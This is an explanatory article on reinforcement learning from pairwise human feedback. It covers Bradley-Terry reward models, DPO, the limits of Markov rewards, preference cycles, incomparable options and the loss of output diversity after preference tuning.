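# Which tasks can be framed as preference comparisons, and where pairwise feedback fails

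## How pairwise comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs, for cases where nobody can write down a formula for success. The judgement is usually a pairwise comparison, in which someone picks the better of two responses to the same request. Developers of language models apply RLHF after a first round of training on very large amounts of text. After that first round, the model can produce both good and bad writing, and training on the comparisons makes the good writing more likely.

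The designer is the person or organisation that decides what the system should do. The annotator makes the comparisons and may be a paid worker, a user of a chat product or another AI model. The annotator's idea of "better" can differ from the designer's, and only the annotator's gets into the data.

### From a click to a score

Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhymes about a small round bowl, and the other wrote looser verse with a joke about a three-second memory. An annotator who prefers the second poem clicks on it, which records the prompt, the winning response and the losing one, but not the reason for the choice.

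A pairwise comparison records which response won but not by how much, which makes it ordinal feedback. Cardinal feedback would also include the size of the difference. Annotators sometimes provide some of this information. For example, Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

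A policy is the system's rule for behaving; for a language model, it is the probability the model gives each response to each prompt. A trajectory is a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as a long conversation or an agent's run through a coding job. Annotators can compare two trajectories just as they compare two poems. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the designer's standards. Comparisons are needed because the designer usually can't write the utility function down. A reward model, which is a second model trained on the feedback to score each output, stands in for it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which developers often build the reward model from the language model itself by adding a layer that outputs a single number.

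To get from clicks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

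Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the recorded clicks look as probable as possible. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

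averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model scores the second goldfish poem 1 point above the first. If the annotator picked the second poem, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked the first, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is correspondingly larger. Over many clicks the scores settle where the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as they can. If the second poem wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1.

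The reward model learns cardinal scores even though each annotator's choice is only ordinal. The extra information comes from disagreement between annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a split of about three to one corresponds to a score gap of 1. If one poem wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, discusses the same problem in small taste tests, where some products never beat certain others and the ordinary estimates go to the limits of their range.

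### Why the scores have no fixed zero

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same clicks as scores of 102 and 101. For the same reason, the psychologist Thurstone had to choose a zero point when he turned students' comparisons of crimes into a scale of seriousness in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He set vagrancy at zero because it came out lowest.

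With language models, the scores are less constrained, because a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing any comparison. Annotators compare two poems about a goldfish or two answers to a tax question, but not a poem with a tax answer. Bradley states the general condition for placing items on a common scale, which is that every group of items must be linked to the rest by some comparison. The responses to each prompt have no such link to responses to other prompts. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. The reward model still outputs scores that look comparable across prompts, say 5 for the poem and 3 for the tax answer, but the annotators' choices don't support the conclusion that the poem is better.

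Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does no harm in training, at least in principle. The policy only chooses among responses to that prompt, so the best policy stays the same. The constant does matter to anyone who wants to use the scores for something else, such as finding the prompts on which a system does badly.

### From scores to a changed model

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Simply maximising the score would be risky. The reward model has learned from responses that the starting model wrote, and its scores become less trustworthy as the new responses move away from those. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving:

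$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward under the new policy $\pi$. The second measures distance from the starting policy using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ over the new policy's responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this distance. Rafailov and colleagues mention that the penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

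This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, take each response's starting probability, multiply it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and divide by $Z(x)$, the total for that prompt, so that the probabilities again add up to one. (Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which is why the per-prompt constant drops out.) Here is what the solution does to three responses with made-up rewards:

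| Response | Reward | Starting probability | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |

In the last column, at $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives C practically every time. Yet C's score is only 1 point above B's, so on the Bradley-Terry model more than a quarter of annotators would pick B over C. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by about 2.7, which equals the odds at which annotators favour C. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the ratio by that factor to the tenth power, about 22,000. The penalty setting, which annotators never see, therefore determines whether the model favours the majority's choice mildly or almost always gives it. The solution also uses the scores as if they were exact, so any error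 in the differences between them directly affects the model's behaviour.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model trained on the clicks scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation) makes the responses that score well after the penalty more probable. Developers repeat this process over many prompts.

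Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that a response's reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its new and its starting probability, plus a constant for the prompt. Because that constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, the developer can write the loss on the clicks directly in terms of the language model's own probabilities and train on it in a single stage:

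$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since it needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling of new responses during training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that DPO and the two-stage method reach the same best policy given unlimited data and networks able to represent both the true reward and the ideal policy. The two-stage method can do better if only the policy network is too limited, while DPO can do better if only the reward model is. They also constructed a task in which the true reward depends on just a few features and the two-stage method needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

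The choice between the two is secondary, though, when deciding whether comparisons suit a task. Both fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, and neither can recover information missing from them.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Comparisons came into use where people could judge something but had no instrument to measure it. Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairings of nineteen offences and told them to underline the more serious one in each, guessing if necessary. He turned their answers into a scale by assuming that if 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C do. His companion paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, sets out the theory. Each item has a typical position on a scale, a judge's impression of it fluctuates around that position, and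 the win rate reflects how much the fluctuations of the two items overlap. The simplest version assumes that all items fluctuate equally. It closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

Thurstone's scale described the students' judgments reasonably well. From the fitted values he predicted that 83% of them would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did, though other predictions missed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. He claimed only to have measured how serious these students thought the offenses were, and he allowed that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

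The argument that comparing is easy comes from the statisticians, not from Thurstone's two papers. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 for use in tasting food, though Ernst Zermelo seems to have had it first, in 1929, for rating chess players. Bradley explains that when a response is subjective, people find it easier to evaluate a few items at a time, and their senses tire less. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Pooling their choices hid a real disagreement about taste. The pooled choices showed little difference between the diets, but each judge's choices taken separately showed a good deal. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other.

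In reinforcement learning, the complaint was that numerical rewards can be arbitrary. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Zhao and colleagues, which used simulated chemotherapy to learn how to set a patient's dose. The learning algorithm needed a numerical reward, so Zhao's team had to choose four thresholds and eight scores covering tumour size, the patient's wellness and death. They set the reward for death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this number rather arbitrary and add that Zhao's team had noticed how strongly such choices affected the results.

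They instead compared simulated courses of treatment. A course the patient survives ranks above one that ends in death. If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other when its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both no greater. All other pairs, including two courses that end in death, count as incomparable. On 200 new simulated patients, the dosing policy learned this way had a lower death rate than four fixed doses and a random one. This shows the approach can work, but it is weak evidence that comparisons work better than numerical rewards, because the test did not include a policy trained on Zhao's.

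The study also avoided the arbitrary number partly by not deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. Incomparable pairs produced no training data. The Bradley-Terry model has no category for incomparable pairs and places every response to a prompt on a single scale, whether or not the annotator could have said how to weigh one quality against another.

Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into modern deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and the case for them has stayed much the same since. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) still start from the observation that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Lambert adds that judging a good answer is easier than writing one. He says developers use preferences when a task has no right answer, and so no verifiable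 reward that an automatic check could compute.

These are reasons to think that annotators can supply comparisons cheaply, but they don't establish that the comparisons reflect what the designer wants, and the training procedure gives no warning when they don't. Pukdee and colleagues show that when annotators' choices violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, fitting the model still produces scores. These scores approximate the choices as closely as the model allows, with the most weight on the pairs that appear most often in the data. Before relying on the method for a particular task, a designer therefore needs to know whether the goal can be stated as comparisons between outputs and, if so, whether the comparisons annotators actually make recover that goal.

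## Whether the goal is a ranking of outputs at all

Training on comparisons produces one score for each output, so it suits only goals that such scores can express. "Write clearer summaries" is one such goal, because clearer summaries can have higher scores. Other goals fit only if the designer scores whole documents instead of single sentences. Some preferences fit no set of scores, because they are circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) or leave two good options unranked.

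### Three ways to state a task

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer, Alice, who already has a task in mind can always find a reward that conveys it to a learning agent, Bob. The reward must be Markov, meaning that the number Bob receives at each step depends only on his current state, his action and perhaps the next state. Bob maximises the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less.

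Alice might state her task as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. She might instead order the policies, calling some great, some good and some dangerous, and leaving the rest unranked. Or she might order trajectories, which is closest to what annotators do when they compare two conversations. Such an ordering can convey a task such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reach the subgoal in under twenty".

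A reward expresses the task if the totals it produces meet all of Alice's requirements. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict requirement is that they all tie for the highest total. A looser requirement lets their totals differ, as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three ways of stating a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one such task, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. No reward based only on the current square and the current move gives the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up, always down) higher totals than all the others.

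### Why "exactly one of two" has no per-step score

The proof uses an even smaller task, with two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. $V_{12}$ is the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the values of the other three policies are labeled the same way. Alice wants the policies with values $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$, and rejects those with $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$.

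Suppose that Bob visits both states on the same schedule whatever he does. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states, and let $R_0(i)$ and $R_1(j)$ be the rewards for taking action $i$ in the first and action $j$ in the second. Then

$$V_{ij} = w_0R_0(i) + w_1R_1(j),$$

and adding up the two wanted policies gives

$$V_{12}+V_{21} = w_0\big[R_0(1)+R_0(2)\big] + w_1\big[R_1(1)+R_1(2)\big] = V_{11}+V_{22}.$$

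If both wanted policies beat both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right, but the two are always equal. If $V_{12}$ is higher than both $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$, then $V_{21}$ has to be lower than both, so any reward that ranks one wanted policy first ranks the other last.

This argument assumes a fixed visiting schedule. When Bob's actions affect which state comes next, Abel and colleagues rely on the standard result that any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action in a single state. The two wanted policies differ in both states, so changing either one in a single state produces an unwanted policy. If a wanted policy is suboptimal, then some unwanted policy beats it. If both are optimal, so is any policy that combines their choices, including the unwanted ones. They conclude that no choice of environment dynamics or discounting solves the problem.

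### The unit that gets the score

The same structure occurs in ordinary writing. Suppose a designer accepts British or American spelling, as long as each document is consistent. A document has two sentences, each containing one word that is spelled differently in the two conventions. The designer accepts the all-British and all-American versions and rejects the two mixed ones. If each sentence is scored separately and the document's score is the sum, then by the algebra above, the two consistent versions together score exactly as much as the two mixed ones.

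Scoring whole documents removes the problem. A consistent document gets 1 and a mixed one gets 0, and annotators who read whole documents can compare them by the same standard.

Even when annotators see whole documents, a reward model that adds up sentence scores can miss their preference for consistency. Suppose they pick the consistent document 90% of the time. Comparisons of British–British with British–American raise the score of a British second sentence, and comparisons of American–American with American–British lower it by the same amount. If both kinds are equally common, the fitted scores come out equal, and the model gives each document a 50% chance of being preferred. This is a practical worry in robotics and other multi-step tasks. As Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, many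 reward-learning methods use a model that takes a single step as its input, including the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

A designer could also pick American spelling and reward it sentence by sentence, which produces consistent documents. The impossibility result applies to the stronger requirement that both conventions rank above every mixture. Whether a designer needs that depends on why both conventions were acceptable. If nobody cares which one the system uses, little is lost by choosing, but if half the users write British English, rewarding only American spelling replaces the original goal with a different one.

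### A test for small tasks

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take a given action in a given state, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin $\epsilon$, and returns them if that margin is above zero. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action.

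The spelling task shows how the procedure detects failure. Let $b_2$ and $a_2$ be the scores of the second sentence in British and American spelling. A British–British text must beat a British–American one, so $b_2 \geq a_2+\epsilon$. An American–American text must beat an American–British one, so $a_2 \geq b_2+\epsilon$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \geq 2\epsilon$, so no positive margin exists.

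The procedure's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real numbers. If rewards must come from a finite set, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Nobody can list every state and acceptable policy of a language model, so for such systems the procedure is useful only on a miniature version of the task. Even then, the result may not carry over to the full task. Abel and colleagues construct two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. Some reward expresses the task in each environment alone, but no single reward that depends only on the state works in both.

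To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and ran the procedure on 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The procedure succeeded noticeably more often under the looser requirement than under the strict tie. Success became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the proof, because a reward has to rule out more mixtures of two acceptable policies when they differ more. The failures therefore aren't confined to hand-built puzzles, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of real tasks fail, since designers don't choose acceptable behaviour at random.

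A second experiment used a textbook grid with a goal square, a fire square and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The designer accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Under either one, an agent next to the fire makes the safe move, at right angles to the direction it needs to go, and advances only when it slips. An agent trained on a reward derived from these two policies quickly learned one of them. An agent trained on the usual reward still behaved slightly differently after learning had settled, so a conventional reward that looks reasonable can encode a different task from the one the designer intended.

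### Giving the scorer more to look at

The main reply to these counterexamples is that Alice defined the state too narrowly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences over histories (everything that has happened so far) and over gambles between histories. They ask what conditions those preferences must meet for a reward to represent them.

Four of the conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Completeness means that any two options are ranked or tied. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that if A is at least as good as B, mixing both with the same chance of C doesn't change that. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Together, these conditions guarantee a utility function over whole histories. A per-step reward then always exists if it may depend on the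 entire past, because each step's reward can be the amount by which that step raises the utility. However, computing this reward may require perfect memory of the past.

A reward that depends only on the latest step must meet a fifth condition. In simplified form, adding the same opening to two continuations must not reverse which one is better. Consistent spelling violates this, because a British second sentence is better after a British first one and worse after an American one. Bowling and colleagues say the "exactly one of two" task also violates it, and credit a 2022 follow-up by Abel and colleagues with showing that a richer state resolves the problem. For spelling, the state can simply record which convention the document has used so far, so that each sentence can earn 1 point for matching it.

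A designer can therefore check whether anything earlier in the output could change which continuation is better. If so, whatever assigns the scores needs access to the earlier part. That is often easy for a chatbot, since the reward model can read the prompt and the whole response. It is harder for long agent runs. Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards partly because rewards that depend on the full history become much harder to learn as the history grows. The two teams agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the designer is free to change the state.

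Adding more state doesn't resolve every counterexample. In another of the 2021 cases, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in what it does in a state neither policy ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because on their account policies that produce the same histories are equally good. That is reasonable for a theory of goals, but a designer may also care how a system would behave in a situation that never came up in training. Annotators comparing outputs can't reward differences in that behavior, because the outputs don't show them.

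Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, they proved whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. The table lists four of the 17, each with a goal it cannot express.

| Form of objective | What gets a score | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Each step by itself | Spell consistently, in either convention |
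| Reward machine | Each step, with a finite memory of earlier ones | Take a certain action at some point, however late |
| Linear temporal logic | The whole trajectory, as true or false | Rank three fixed trajectories as good, better and best |
| Function of the trajectory | The whole trajectory, as a number | Produce a certain trajectory in at least half of all runs, with no credit for more |

The reward machine fails in its row because discounting makes its totals change smoothly as the policy changes. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the action at each step will eventually take it, but smooth totals can't separate that policy sharply enough from one that never will. The function of the trajectory is the closest match to scoring a complete response, and it handles the spelling task easily. It fails in its row because that goal concerns how often something happens across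 many runs, which can't be determined from a single run.

Subramani and colleagues found no form that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Some of their results also depend on generous definitions, such as allowing any function to be applied to a trajectory's total. In practice, it makes sense to choose the smallest unit that contains everything the judgement depends on.

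### Preferences that run in a circle

Scoring whole outputs still assumes that the preferences between them are transitive. Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three.

If annotators see each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, and here each response wins half of its comparisons. The scores are the same as if the annotators had tossed coins, so they don't reflect the two-to-one majorities.

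The result can be worse if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose they compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C, and the win rates stay the same. The fitted scores then put A about 0.3 above C and C about 0.3 above B. This ranking comes entirely from the choice of which pairs to show, and it contradicts two of the three majorities, since most annotators prefer C to A and B to C. With equal starting probabilities and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the trained model would give A about 95% of the time.

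Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for when such distortions can't occur. Each response must have a positive number attached to it such that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds around any triangle of responses must therefore multiply to 1. In the cycle above, the odds are 2 for each pair, so the product is 8 and the condition fails. This condition, the Bradley-Terry form, holds if winning responses come from one source and losing responses come independently from another. If someone makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent and the model may well be wrong.

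More data doesn't fix a model that can't represent the preferences. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences and 6.6 on the altered ones. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so a developer looking only at the scores would not have noticed the larger error.

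How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls built-in transitivity a decisive disadvantage of the usual models, because real preferences may contain cycles. That claim is only about what can happen, so a designer has to measure the rate for the task at hand. The usual data, with only one pair of responses per prompt, can't reveal it, because a cycle needs at least three responses. Thurstone's students compared every offence with every other, and a small version of that design would be enough. The designer could take a sample of prompts, write three responses to each, and have annotators judge all three pairs repeatedly. With 30 independent judgements per pair, a cycle as strong as the one above would differ from chance by about three standard errors. Doing the same for each annotator separately, or for an AI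 model acting as the annotator, would show whether the cycle lies in individual judgements or only in the pooled ones.

### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

One way to handle preference cycles is to give up on scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a preference model that predicts which of two responses wins, so it can represent a cycle. The goal of training is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same idea under the name "minimax winner".

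In the example, the unbeaten policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Against an opponent that always answers A, it draws when it answers A, wins a third of the time when it answers B, and wins two thirds of the time when it answers C, which averages to exactly half. A policy that always gives the same answer loses to at least one other answer. If the Bradley-Terry scores are equal, training does not push the policy away from where it started. If the starting policy gave A 80% of the time, it would keep doing so, and a rival that always answered C would beat it about 62% of the time.

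This approach makes optimisation harder, because the target moves as the policy changes. The 2023 work proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy. It proves that, in a simplified setting, the algorithm's final iteration reaches the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises moving away from the initial policy. It tests the algorithm on text summarisation, while the minimax-winner work tests its method on simulated control tasks with a range of preference functions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simpler scheme in which the policy plays against itself. It proves that the scheme converges but finds a possible stability problem, adds a step to address it, and applies the modified scheme to language models.

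An unbeaten policy can still leave users dissatisfied. If the cycle comes from three groups of users with different tastes, the even mixture gives each group its favourite a third of the time and its least favourite just as often. A system that could identify the group making the request could give each group its favourite instead. In that case, the designer would gain more from recording who made each comparison than from a new training algorithm.

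### Options that neither win nor tie

Completeness can fail as well. Suppose a user asks for comments on a first novel. Response A is a blunt, thorough critique, and response B is a warm letter about what already works. After careful reading, an annotator can't call either one better. That could mean the responses are equally good, or that candour and encouragement can't be compared here. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all. They mention that philosophers discuss virtues such as justice and mercy as an example of the latter.

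A small improvement to A helps to separate the two possibilities. If we correct a factual slip in A, the annotator clearly prefers the corrected version, A-plus, to A. If A and B were exactly equal, the annotator should also prefer A-plus to B. If the annotator still can't choose between A-plus and B, then A and B were not equal, and "neither is better" did not mean a tie.

The test isn't conclusive. The annotator may need more time or information, and Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, list decisions under such limits separately from comparisons that lack any common basis. People may also judge very different responses less reliably than similar ones, so that noise in their judgments hides the effect of a small improvement. Testing larger improvements helps distinguish these explanations from incomparability, but some doubt will usually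 remain.

Either way, a forced choice records the pair as if the two outputs were comparable. Suppose annotators pick A-plus over A 90% of the time and split evenly on both A against B and A-plus against B. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this, because if A and B have equal scores, A-plus must beat B 90% of the time too. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts B halfway between the others, so that A-plus beats B 64% of the time and B beats A just as often. This fit ranks all three, even though annotators couldn't say whether B was better or worse than either of the others. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal starting probabilities, the trained model would give the corrected critique more than 99% of the time and almost never the warm letter.

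Annotators also might not split evenly. If they settle hard cases by picking the shorter response, the data will show a steady preference for brevity that looks just like a considered one. A "tie" button avoids the forced guess but records equal and incomparable options the same way. It is better to offer a separate "can't compare" answer, then slightly improve one output in a sample of those pairs and ask again.

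Game-based training handles this example better. A-plus and B each win at least half the time against everything else, and so does any mixture of them, while A, the critique with the slip, loses to A-plus. The training therefore rules out A and allows both good responses, but something other than the comparisons still has to determine how often the system gives each one.

Rahmani and colleagues let preferences leave some outcomes unranked from the start. In their example, Bob has a bee robot with a limited battery to pollinate his tulips, daisies and orchids. He most wants the robot to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind. He least wants it to manage only daisies, only orchids or nothing. In between are "two kinds, not starting with tulips" and "tulips only", which he doesn't rank against each other. One of their methods compares policies by the chance of reaching each outcome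 or something Bob ranks above it. Suppose two policies each have a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, but the remaining 30% is the chance of two kinds under one policy and of tulips only under the other. Neither is better by this standard. A policy with a 40% chance of the best outcome, 30% of two kinds and 30% of the worst is worse than the first of these, so the method discards it. Bob then has to choose among the policies that no other policy improves on.

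## Goals that only a set of outputs can meet

Some goals concern how often a system does something or whether it treats similar users alike, so no single output can meet or fail them. A chatbot that tells every user the same joke lacks variety, even if the joke is good. A system that is "90% sure" of a wrong answer may still be well calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. If a designer wants a system to refuse at most 5% of harmless medical questions, whether one more refusal is too many depends on how often it refuses the others. And if two similar users ask what salary to request and one gets a lower figure, each reply may look reasonable on its own.

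Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so they don't compare the two users' replies with each other. The designer can't use the reward model to check for equal treatment, because its scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives two similar cases. There is no reason to prefer "a female software engineer" to "a male software engineer", or 3 to 5 as a random digit, but people can prefer one set of such answers to another.

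### A coin flip under preference training

Suppose a model should name red or blue at random. If it says blue with probability $p$, its average score is

$$p\,r_{\text{blue}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{red}}.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it is either flat or highest at one end, and no pair of scores makes $p = 0.5$ the single best choice. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy can put the best $p$ somewhere in the middle, but its exact value depends on that policy and on $\beta$.

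Suppose a model says blue half the time before training, and annotators with no basis for choosing pick blue 55% of the time. The score gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of blue by $e^{0.20/0.05}$, or about 55, so the model then says blue 98% of the time. If 100 annotators chose by tossing coins, they would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time, so the 55% need not reflect any preference for blue.

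| Starting share of blue | Annotators pick blue | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 55% | 83% | 97% | 99.5% |

Strong optimisation explains the rise from 55% to 98% in the first row, but not the third row, where the model says blue 80% of the time at every setting even though annotators pick each colour equally often. As with the preference cycle, equal scores leave the starting policy unchanged, so this failure comes from the comparison format. At $\beta = 0.05$, annotators would have to pick red 51.7% of the time to bring the model to an even split, and nobody could know that from looking at a single pair.

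Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At these settings, the optimal policy picks the same one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people hardly care which. People's preferences are often closely split on responses to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 independent judgements per pair of such responses and found a lot of disagreement on average.

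### How much variety training removes

The best-known early measurements are in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with a reward model, with $\beta$ at 0.05. After each stage, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after the second stage, though a test for logical contradictions found no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The same comparison on models trained to follow general instructions showed no clear effect, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

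Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty. In theory this should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, but variety fell further, and so did performance. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, so a designer can't predict the final variety from $\beta$.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) later followed models through more stages of training. The study drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 published versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The Think and Instruct versions were trained on demonstrations, then with DPO on comparisons, and then with reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the untuned model's variety.

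| Version | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before it was trained on any comparisons. Its demonstrations came from only two other models, whereas Instruct's came from several sources. The figures don't isolate the effect of DPO, since Instruct began from the already narrowed Think model and the two used different comparison data, but they do show that comparisons didn't cause all of the loss. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in poems continued by successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The poems' variety score was 45.4% for the untuned model, 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO.

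Some of the variety lost in tuning doesn't matter, because it consisted of different wrong answers. On short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss remained when they compared correct answers alone, but on instructions with checkable format rules, 83% remained. In creative writing, the fully trained Think and Instruct models beat the untuned model more than 97% of the time, but their stories had much less variety, so a reader of many would find them repetitive.

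To measure repetition across finished models, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

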